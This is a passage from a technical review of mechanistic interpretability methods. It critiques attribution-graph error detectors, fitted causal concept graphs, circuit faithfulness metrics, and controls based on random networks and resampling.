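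Probes of internal vectors face the same problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUROC of 75.8, but prompt length and required proof depth alone reached 68.6. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty but can leave others. In 78% of such pairs in that study, the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one, so a probe could separate them by timing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a group of probes only slightly outperformed a rule based on length, and with one of two training schemes the difference could have been due to chance.

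According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), most probing studies omit the obvious control, a classifier given only the question's visible properties, such as its length, subject and keywords. CRV, CodeCircuit and the study of retrieved documents omit it too. At least one study of attribution graphs has included a similarly simple baseline. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used graph statistics to predict how well a probe would work at each layer, and they were much better predictors than layer depth. This suggests that graph shape contains information, though not necessarily about errors.

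### The same features without the graph

Even with length and difficulty ruled out as explanations, the graph's arrows might be unnecessary for detecting errors. A transcoder provides a list of active features and their strengths before anyone calculates how they affect each other. The decisive control for CRV is to train the same kind of classifier on that list alone, using the same steps, then measure how much adding the graph statistics improves detection. Both versions should also receive the text's length, the step's position and the model's output probabilities.

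Zhao and colleagues did not run this test. Their ablation comes closest, but after they removed topology, the remaining statistics still included influence scores, which depend on the arrows. Their probes are not a substitute either, because they use averaged internal vectors instead of transcoder features.

Features without a graph can predict errors quite well. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs to represent a whole reasoning step at a time. A simple classifier on these features distinguished right steps from wrong ones in GSM8K with 79–81% accuracy, compared with 70% for a naive baseline. On harder mathematics problems, even features from an ordinary SAE reached 87%, against 71% for the baseline. These results aren't directly comparable with CRV's because the experiments used different models and a different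 measure, but they make it plausible that much of CRV's signal comes from which features are active.

In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) ran an appropriate control on a different kind of graph, whose arrows show how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. They gave four existing error detectors the "curvature" of each arrow, which compares its strength with that of its neighbours. For comparison, they gave the same detectors only the arrows' strengths. A detector would score 1 if it found the first error in every wrong solution and raised no false alarms on correct ones.

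| Detector | Original | With arrow strengths | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe, which reads every token of a step | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| Probe of a step's final token | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.304 |

The arrangement of the graph helped ReProbe clearly more than the strengths alone did, but it added almost nothing to the final-token probe. Whether a graph helps may therefore depend on what information the detector already has. This is a reason to test CRV against a strong classifier on CRV's own transcoder features rather than a weak probe.

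### From a warning to a diagnosis

If CRV passed these tests, it would still show only that graphs contain extra information about errors. A high error score predicts that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which words misled the model or what a successful run would have done differently. It also doesn't identify which step of the computation to inspect, because CRV draws its graph at the end of the written step, after the model has produced the wrong number, and the graph explains the choice of the next token. Graphs drawn just before the step gave lower AUROCs for Boolean problems (68.66) and arithmetic (85.95), and they explain the step's first token, which may come well before the mistake.

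The best argument that CRV helps with diagnosis is that its score led the researchers to the multiplication feature. Using a detector this way is sensible because it can help an analyst choose which of thousands of graphs to read. But the explanation came from reading that graph and changing a feature, and a detector that needs less computation might have flagged the same step. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CRV takes far more computation than ordinary detectors and recommend it for research rather than everyday checking. Its value therefore depends on whether graphs make errors easier to explain. The two repairs suggest that they do, but do not measure it.

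Detectors trained on right and wrong answers are especially unsuited to finding shortcuts. If the biography classifier correctly labels a woman a nurse because of the word "she", the detector would learn to treat that graph as an example of sound reasoning. A shortcut detector would need labels that describe how the classifier reached its answer. Researchers could create these by changing "she" to "he" in each biography and marking the cases where the answer changes. The detector could then learn what the graphs of those cases have in common, including the ones where the original answer was correct.

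## Concept graphs fitted to recorded activations

Meherab and colleagues published Causal Concept Graphs in March 2026, partly to help distinguish reasoning from shortcuts. The arrows in these graphs come from equations that predict each feature's recorded activity from the activity of the other features, not from calculations of how one part of the model affects another.

### Fitting the graph

Meherab and colleagues use GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. For each prompt, they average the residual stream at layer 12 over all tokens to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. An SAE with 256 features reconstructs this vector from its 13 most active features. They use 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts) and LogiQA (logic problems). Each benchmark has its own SAE and graph.

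The graph covers the 64 features that are active most often. Let *C* be a table of their activity, with a row for each question and a column for each feature. The method looks for a matrix *W* such that

*C* ≈ *CW*

where *W*(*i*,*j*) is the weight of feature *i* in the prediction of feature *j*. A feature may not predict itself. The fit minimises

squared prediction error + 0.02 × sum of the absolute weights + 0.05 × *h*(*W*)

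The second term pushes weak weights to zero, so most pairs of features end up without an arrow. The third penalises loops:

*h*(*W*) = trace( exp( *W*∘*W* ) ) − 64

Here *W*∘*W* is *W* with every entry squared. The exponential adds up routes of every length through the graph, and the trace, the sum of the diagonal, includes only the routes that return to their starting point. If there are no such routes, the trace is exactly 64 and the penalty is zero.

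The resulting graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA, or about 6% of the entries in *W*. Meherab and colleagues describe the LogiQA graph as the most chain-like and connect this with step-by-step deduction.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

To test whether a graph identifies influential features, the researchers take the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and pair each with a random feature. For each pair, they calculate

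ratio = effect of zeroing the chosen feature / effect of zeroing the random feature

They count the lower number as at least 0.001 and cap the ratio at 10. The average ratio is the Causal Fidelity Score. For comparison, they also choose features in three ways that ignore the graph:

| Features chosen by | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing arrows | 5.729 | 5.461 | 5.771 | 5.654 |
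| Variance of activity | 3.488 | 3.205 | 3.452 | 3.382 |
| Size of activity | 2.552 | 2.399 | 2.487 | 2.479 |
| Chance | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.032 |

The gaps are large and statistically significant, but the effects in the formula are not effects on GPT-2 Medium. For question *n*, the fitted equations predict the activity of feature *j* as

*C*(*n*,1) *W*(1,*j*) + *C*(*n*,2) *W*(2,*j*) + … + *C*(*n*,64) *W*(64,*j*)

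Setting feature *i* to zero removes the term *C*(*n*,*i*) *W*(*i*,*j*) and leaves the others alone. The score adds up the size of this change over all questions, then averages over the features that *i* points to. Since SAE activity is never negative and only arrows with weights above 0.01 count, this comes to

effect of *i* = total activity of *i* × average weight of its outgoing arrows

Both numbers are known once the graph is fitted. The test doesn't involve running the language model, so the score would be the same even if none of the graph's arrows matched anything in GPT-2 Medium.

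It is also circular, because the same matrix is used to select the features and to measure their effects. A feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero by definition. Choosing features with many arrows avoids these zeros, which can still occur when features are chosen by variance or activity.

The zeros matter even more when they fall on the random feature. Suppose a chosen feature has an effect of 20. The ratio is 2.5 if the random feature has an effect of 8. If the random feature has no arrows, the ratio is 20 / 0.001 = 20,000, which the cap reduces to 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap this way, and they report in their appendix that most random features have no outgoing arrows. If "most" means more than half, the capped pairs contribute over 5 of the 5.65 points. In the remaining pairs, the chosen feature's effect would be at most about 1.3 times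 the random one's on average.

The researchers argue that the cap makes the score a conservative lower bound. Raising the cap to 20 would lift the score for the same graphs above 10, but this shows only that the score depends heavily on a constant they picked. They suggest a better version that draws random features only from those with at least one outgoing arrow.

The chance score of 1.032 does not fit the published formula either. If half of the features had no arrows, a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature with arrows to one without, and most of these would score 10. Those pairs alone would bring the average to about 2.5. The paper describes the chance score as near 1 "by construction" and reports the same mean and spread for all three benchmarks, so the researchers probably calculated it some other way.

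In one experiment, they remove the loop penalty, which lowers the score to 4.2. They take this as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. Another possible reason for the lower score is that a graph without the penalty has more arrows, so fewer features would have no arrows and fewer ratios would be capped.

### Arrows within one layer

Even with a better score, the arrows could not describe direct effects between the features, because the features all come from layer 12. Averaging over tokens doesn't change this, since a layer-12 feature at one token can affect later tokens only in layers after 12 while the model reads a prompt.

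The correlations in the fitted equations must therefore have other sources. One is a hidden common cause. In science questions about food chains, for instance, earlier layers might activate features for both predators and plants. The fitted graph could then have an arrow between these features even though ablating either would leave the other unchanged. The SAE itself is another source, because it keeps only the 13 most active features, so a feature that becomes more active can displace another.

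Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, tried to add order by fitting arrows across tokens as well as within them. They used one layer of Pythia-160M and allowed gaps of up to 20 tokens. On synthetic data that followed their equations, the method recovered the true relations well. On real text, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed", since American appeal rulings often contain the two words in that order. But the model was given existing text, so the legal text explains both features, and the earlier one could not have caused the later one at the same layer. Such an arrow may describe the input text well without being a step in how the model processes it.

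### Which way an arrow points

Correlation alone often can't determine an arrow's direction. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note that many graphs can fit the same observations, so choosing among them requires further assumptions. They add more varied data by having a language model rewrite texts to change one concept at a time, such as a patient's sensitivity to light. However, their graphs connect concepts that the model labels as present in a text, rather than its internal features.

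In a least-squares fit with a loop penalty, the direction of an arrow can depend on the scale of the recorded activations. Suppose feature A has a variance of 4, feature B has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Either feature can then predict a quarter of the other's variance. An arrow from B to A explains 1 unit of variance and an arrow from A to B explains only 0.25, so the arrow from B to A gives the better fit. Dividing all of A's values by 4 changes nothing in the model, but it reduces A's variance to 0.25. An arrow from B to A then explains only about 0.06 units, so the arrow from A to B gives the better fit.

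*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) found that methods of this kind can infer the causal order from the variances in common synthetic benchmarks, and perform worse when the data is rescaled to equal variances. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) showed that changing the variances can control the graph such a method predicts. Meherab and colleagues use the same kind of fit and don't report rescaling their features, so some of their arrows may point from one feature to another only because the second varies more.

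### Too little data, and nearly empty prompts

Meherab and colleagues trained each SAE, which has more than half a million weights, on 300 averaged vectors. They used the same 300 questions to fit the graph and to calculate its score. Their significance tests use five runs of the procedure with different random seeds, all on those questions, so the tests measure how stable the procedure is, not whether the graph's arrows would hold on new questions.

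The LogiQA result is the clearest reason for caution. According to the paper's chart, the LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores each question's context in a separate field. ARC-Challenge prompts averaged 22.6 words and StrategyQA prompts 9.6. Yet LogiQA has the highest score, and the researchers associate its graph with sequential deduction, even though a model can't deduce the answer to a logic problem when the prompt leaves out almost all of it.

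Meherab and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their equations are linear, their features come from one layer, and they tested only one model. A classifier identified the type of reasoning from the features with 100% accuracy, but they say it may have relied on the format of the prompts. They call their variance baseline "ROME-style", after an editing method that uses causal tracing, but say that it leaves out the tracing. They also warn against treating a graph as a complete explanation.

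The paper doesn't diagnose any failures or identify any shortcuts. Its graphs have no node for the model's answer, and the experiments don't take into account whether GPT-2 Medium answered correctly.

### Taking the order from the layers

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of direction by allowing arrows only from earlier parts of a model to later ones. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each later feature from earlier ones, with a penalty that removes weak arrows. They first tried it on components of 16 small artificial transformers whose true circuits are known. On average, it drew 0.44 false arrows per circuit and missed 1.90 true ones. It was about as accurate as a leading method based on estimated interventions, and faster. But the circuits average only 3.3 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would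 have just 3.3 errors on average, compared with CircuitLasso's 2.3.

Fixing the order doesn't remove hidden common causes. In a graph of GPT-2 judging whether sentences are grammatical, CircuitLasso linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two often occur in the same training sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry."

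They did ablate features in GPT-2 itself, and their circuits accounted for its judgements about as well as circuits found with the method of Marks and colleagues. These ablations test the nodes, but they tested the arrows only by deleting them from the fitted equations. The Causal Fidelity Score has the same limitation.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment on professors and nurses. On Gemma 2 9B, the original classifier's worst-group accuracy was 23.4%. Removing gender features and retraining raised it to 91.5% in about 2 minutes of computation, while SHIFT reached 90.3% in about 18. But this version uses features from one layer, with no arrows between them. It also trains a new classifier directly on those features and removes gender from that classifier, not the original. So it quickly builds a fairer classifier but doesn't explain why the original relied on gender.

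### Interventions in the running model

Some researchers have combined correlations with interventions on the model. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activity across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features that are active in many contexts, they treated connected features as a group. When they switched off the group for China and amplified the group for Nigeria during a question about China's language, Gemma answered "English".

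Swaps like this succeeded 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for translations of words and 48% for changes to verbs. This is good evidence that the groups for countries influence the answers. It is little evidence that the arrows inside a group are correct, because features that all represent China would work well together even if none of them activated another.

Researchers can also build a graph entirely from interventions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this for a model trained on gene activity in cells rather than on text. It ablated each of 4,065 features at one layer and measured the features at three later layers, using 20 cells. It found nearly 1.4 million sizeable effects, or 343 per feature, whereas the features in Meherab and colleagues' graphs have about four outgoing arrows each. The models are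 too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that a penalty on arrows can make a model's computation look simpler than it is.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared such an intervention graph with one based on which features were active together. The features that the arrows point to overlapped by 91–95%, but the graphs had no starting features in common, so the study could not check any arrow in one against the other. The direction, size and sign of the effects came only from the interventions.

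Some models reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of words, so an earlier step can cause a later one. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* changes one hidden step at a time in two such systems and measures the effect on later steps and on the answer. Answering Meherab and colleagues' question about how reasoning unfolds requires this kind of experiment.

### From a fitted arrow to a testable one

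Analysts could still use fitted graphs to form hypotheses. Each graph covers many examples, and fitting it takes little computation once the activations are recorded. For the biography classifier, a strong link between a feature for "she" and one for nursing would be a reason to test whether the classifier uses gender as a cue. If the graphs include a node for the answer, an analyst could also fit one to successes and another to failures, then look for links that appear in only one of them.

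Choosing which features to test by correlation alone can miss some that affect the model's answer. In one example, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ranks features by how their activity varies with a behaviour across prompts. On a prompt with the answer "Turkish", ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed that answer's probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

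A fair test of Causal Concept Graphs would run GPT-2 Medium on new questions, ablate the layer-12 features with the most arrows, and measure the changes in later layers and in the answer. It should also ablate random features that are about as active as the chosen ones, for comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this kind of control. It ablates a set of features while keeping the SAE's error, then compares the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active.

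An individual arrow can be tested only if it connects features from different layers. The researcher would change the earlier feature and check whether the later one changes by the amount the arrow's weight predicts, then do the same for pairs that are equally correlated but have no arrow between them. If both kinds of pair respond alike, the arrows give no information beyond the correlations.

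## Testing whether the graph matches the model

An attribution graph needs testing even though its arrows are calculated rather than inferred from correlations. The arrows describe the local replacement model, which may produce the original model's output through different mechanisms. Before using the graph in a diagnosis, an analyst should know how much it leaves out, whether the original model responds to interventions as the graph predicts, and whether a different graph would have passed the same tests.

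### How much of the computation the graph covers

Information is lost at several stages between the model and the diagram that people read. In the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the largest cross-layer transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and in Haiku the error was 21.7%. The uncorrected replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's 50% of the time. The researchers excluded easy cases from this test by keeping only prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

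The replacement score can reveal gaps that don't show up in the completeness score. The per-layer graph about patent examiners had a replacement score of only 0.37, meaning that 63% of the influence on the answer came from error nodes or from nodes that pruning had removed. The cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61. Someone who checked only completeness (0.78 and 0.80) would have thought the two graphs were about equally good.

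Default pruning lowers coverage further, to a completeness of 0.70 for one acronym prompt. Researchers then usually draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues did not score these diagrams because they omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The coverage of the diagrams in their case studies is therefore unknown.

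### Whether interventions have the predicted effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts real effects by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than a feature's direct arrow to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. For pairs of features, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by influence gives the same order as ranking them by effect.

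This is good evidence that the graphs identify the features that matter, but the test was lenient. Influence has no sign, so the researchers ignored the sign of the effects too, and the test would not have caught a graph that confused raising with lowering. Some of the agreement was also nearly automatic, because during the interventions the researchers froze attention and held the MLP outputs fixed in the layers they were changing. Under those conditions, a direct arrow represents multiplication by fixed weights in both the original model and the replacement.

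In such a test, the indirect effects are the informative ones. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit for "professor". Suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of whether the rest of the graph is right. Whether C and the logit also fall depends on the original model's MLP layers, so the graph's predictions could be wrong there. Reporting agreement separately for direct arrows and longer paths would make a figure like 0.72 easier to interpret.

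The researchers also made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared how the internal states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the true shift squared. Two shifts of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would give exactly that error:

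2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

So the predicted shift was probably about the right size at that point, but somewhat off in direction. Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the size became badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation caused the errors in size. A graph is therefore more reliable about which features affect each other than about how strongly, and more reliable over a few layers than over many. This is a problem for diagnosis, which usually needs the whole path from a word in the prompt to the answer.

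The interventions in the case studies mostly succeeded because they were less strict tests of the graph. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They often tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also tended to set features to the negative of their original value instead of to zero, and sometimes went further. In the acronym example, one group of features had little effect on the answer until the intervention was made five times as strong. These choices make weak effects easier to detect, but they also make it easier for a wrong graph to pass. A stricter test would fix the layers and strength in advance and apply the same intervention to features ranked as unimportant in the graph.

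### Blind spots

Some omissions do not lower the coverage scores, because the scores count only what comes from error nodes and a frozen attention pattern is not a node. In the question about the Second World War, frozen attention kept the graph from showing why Haiku chose "(B)", even though every arrow in the graph could be accurate. Interventions that keep attention frozen will miss the problem too. Repeating them with attention free to change would at least show whether attention matters for the prompt.

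Methods from Kamath and colleagues and from Franco and colleagues have reduced this blind spot, but Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 library and list attention attribution as future work.

Error nodes are easier to notice because they do lower the scores, but they can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. Transcoders learn from more typical text, so they reproduce a model's activations poorly on strange prompts, and many of the failures people want to diagnose happen on such prompts.

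Draye and colleagues' replacement scores of about 0.8 indicate that coverage on ordinary prompts has improved in small models, although their transcoders still leave 20–30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. These are overall figures, so coverage of unusual prompts could be much worse. Draye and colleagues also tried training transcoders to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

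The third blind spot can even raise the scores. Cross-layer features merge steps that the model may take separately. For example, the cross-layer graph left out the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Merging shortens the paths, and shorter paths collect fewer errors, so a graph can get a better replacement score by describing fewer of the model's real steps. Per-layer transcoders and Kamath and colleagues' arrows, which span one layer each, keep the steps separate, but their longer paths collect more errors. If a diagnosis depends on a particular intermediate step, drawing the graph with both cross-layer and single-layer methods will show whether that step depends on the method.

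### Testing a circuit on its own

A sparse feature circuit covers a whole dataset, so researchers can test it by switching off everything else and seeing whether the model still does the task. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

faithfulness = ( *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅) ) / ( *m*(*M*) − *m*(∅) )

Here *m* is a measure of performance averaged over the dataset, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, and *M* is the full model. For *m*(*C*), the researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value, and for *m*(∅) they do this to every node. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 1 with every node averaged and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.5. Subtracting *m*(∅) excludes the performance the model can achieve without information about the particular sentence.

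The complement test applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, and the ideal score is 0. It can detect that a circuit is incomplete even when its faithfulness is 1. If two parallel paths can each do the task, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but so does its complement. The complement test is also insufficient on its own, because removing one early feature that everything else depends on would bring the complement's score to 0, though that feature could not do the task by itself. In Pythia-70M, removing only a few features eliminated performance on verb agreement.

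The circuit that Marks and colleagues studied most closely shows how hard it is for a circuit to be both readable and faithful. It chooses the verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun is plural but the subject is singular. Its 86 nodes were few enough to label by hand, and they form two pathways that make sense. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other also detects the subject's number, then uses features that detect the boundary of the inserted clause to move this information to the clause's end. These pathways may well be real, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on the task depended on nodes outside it.

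In Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement tasks, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes generally explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But these scores include error nodes, and performance fell severely when the researchers removed the ones in the residual stream. They also left the earliest layers out of the test, because features there respond to specific words that may not appear in new sentences.

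### How the score depends on the ablation

A single faithfulness score can look more objective than it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit, a set of attention heads that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

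Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Scores were much higher when they ablated connections between components instead of whole components. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token. Some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did.

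The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging the logits first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. The original researchers had averaged the logits first. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even when the circuit does not behave like the model on many prompts.

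Miller and colleagues explain why faithfulness scores that change with the ablation method need not be arbitrary: different ablations test different tasks. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name should come next. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between those sentences. So zero ablation suits a circuit meant to explain why the model produces a name at all, and average ablation suits one meant to explain which name it produces.

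Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers that other researchers compiled from known programs. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the true circuit therefore depends on the ablation. When they defined the true circuit using the same ablation as the search methods, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly. An analyst should choose the ablation to fit the question and report it with the score.

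### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 0.8 is weak evidence for a circuit if an arbitrary circuit of the same size would score as high. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for this and applies them to six published circuits. Three strict tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model has lost all information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is necessary.

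| Circuit | As good as the model | Nothing relevant outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

To test for unnecessary connections, the researchers first estimated how much difference a useless connection makes. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of that path's connections and measured the change, then repeated this many times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing one from a random path. They then gradually removed the least important connections and found that the later-year circuit could lose about half of its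 connections, and the "Mary" circuit about a fifth, with little effect on faithfulness, so a connection's presence in a circuit is weak evidence that the model needs it.

The failures do not mean the circuits are arbitrary. The "Mary" and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two discovered circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. This is a fairly weak test, though, because a random circuit is likely to lack at least one vital connection.

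Shi and colleagues also found that removing the whole model sometimes did less damage than removing the "Mary" or later-year circuit alone, which is a reason to distrust tests that only remove the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, but not when they set activations to zero.

### When several explanations fit equally well

More than one graph could pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

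One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 different circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, so more precise measurements in these tests would not have helped to choose between them.

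The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models have far more components than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

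Circuit tracing produces exactly one graph for a given prompt and transcoder. But a different transcoder would give a graph with different features and arrows, and the two graphs might match the model equally well.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because many of the competing explanations in the small networks were equally simple. A more promising reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Diagnosis often requires even less agreement than that. If every graph that fits the biography classifier contains a path from "she" to "nurse", an analyst can safely say that the classifier uses the pronoun, even if the graphs differ about the steps in between. If only some of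 the graphs contain that path, the analyst needs an experiment for which they predict different results.

Testing a graph against the model may show that more than one graph is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes cases where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations from cases where a network has several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Stricter limits on what counts as an explanation help when the evidence is too weak. Several pathways call for more targeted interventions, and the report should then describe the set of pathways.

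### Results from random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Several of the model's internal components correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on its activations could predict this to some extent.

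Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. Results that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are more troublesome. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found many of these in SAEs trained on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the original. They worked no better than chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

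This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which words are present, and an SAE can recover it. A clear label is therefore not evidence that training created the feature. But the scores did not capture one difference between the networks. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies they remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are insufficient, not that SAEs find nothing real.

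An attribution graph is also used to explain a specific output and predict how interventions will change it. Such explanations and predictions could hardly hold for a random network. Swapping in the Texas features changed Gemma's answer to "Austin", but a random network has no knowledge of state capitals to redirect. The random-network results are therefore a bigger problem for diagnoses based mainly on feature names than for those based on interventions.

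A match with a random network also matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose someone trained the biography classifier on a random copy of Pythia and found an equally strong feature for "she". The diagnosis that the classifier uses a shortcut would still be correct, but it would be wrong to say that the shortcut relied on a concept of gender that Pythia had learned.

These controls don't have to take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising only one part of the model, rotating its internal vectors, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version. If a result is stronger than in each of 20 randomised runs, its p-value is 1 / (20 + 1), or just under 0.05. The paper exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, which seems right for a graph used only to choose what to test next.

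### Stability across prompts and settings

A diagnosis should also survive a second look at similar data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this for circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They redrew each dataset 100 times, sampling with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also tried paraphrased prompts, new prompts of the same kind, different ablations and different ways of averaging. To compare two circuits, they calculated

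overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, have an overlap of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Part of the instability came from the model itself, since a connection's importance varied a great deal from one prompt to the next even when the researchers measured effects exactly. Faster approximations added noise, and the final step of selecting which connections to include amplified it. Suppose the threshold for inclusion is 0.1 and two connections have average effects of 0.11 and 0.09. A slightly different sample could swap these values, so that one connection drops out of the circuit and the other enters, although neither effect has changed much.

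This example also suggests why a diagnosis can stay the same when the circuit changes between searches. The strongest connections may appear every time, while marginal ones appear only sometimes. Different features for "she" might also replace one another without changing the circuit's meaning. It is therefore useful to report how often each group of features appears across repeated searches and how much its total effect varies. The evidence for the shortcut is much stronger if the group for female pronouns appears in nearly every circuit than if it appears in half of them. Variation between prompts can also be informative, because a cue that matters only in some biographies may indicate where the classifier will fail.

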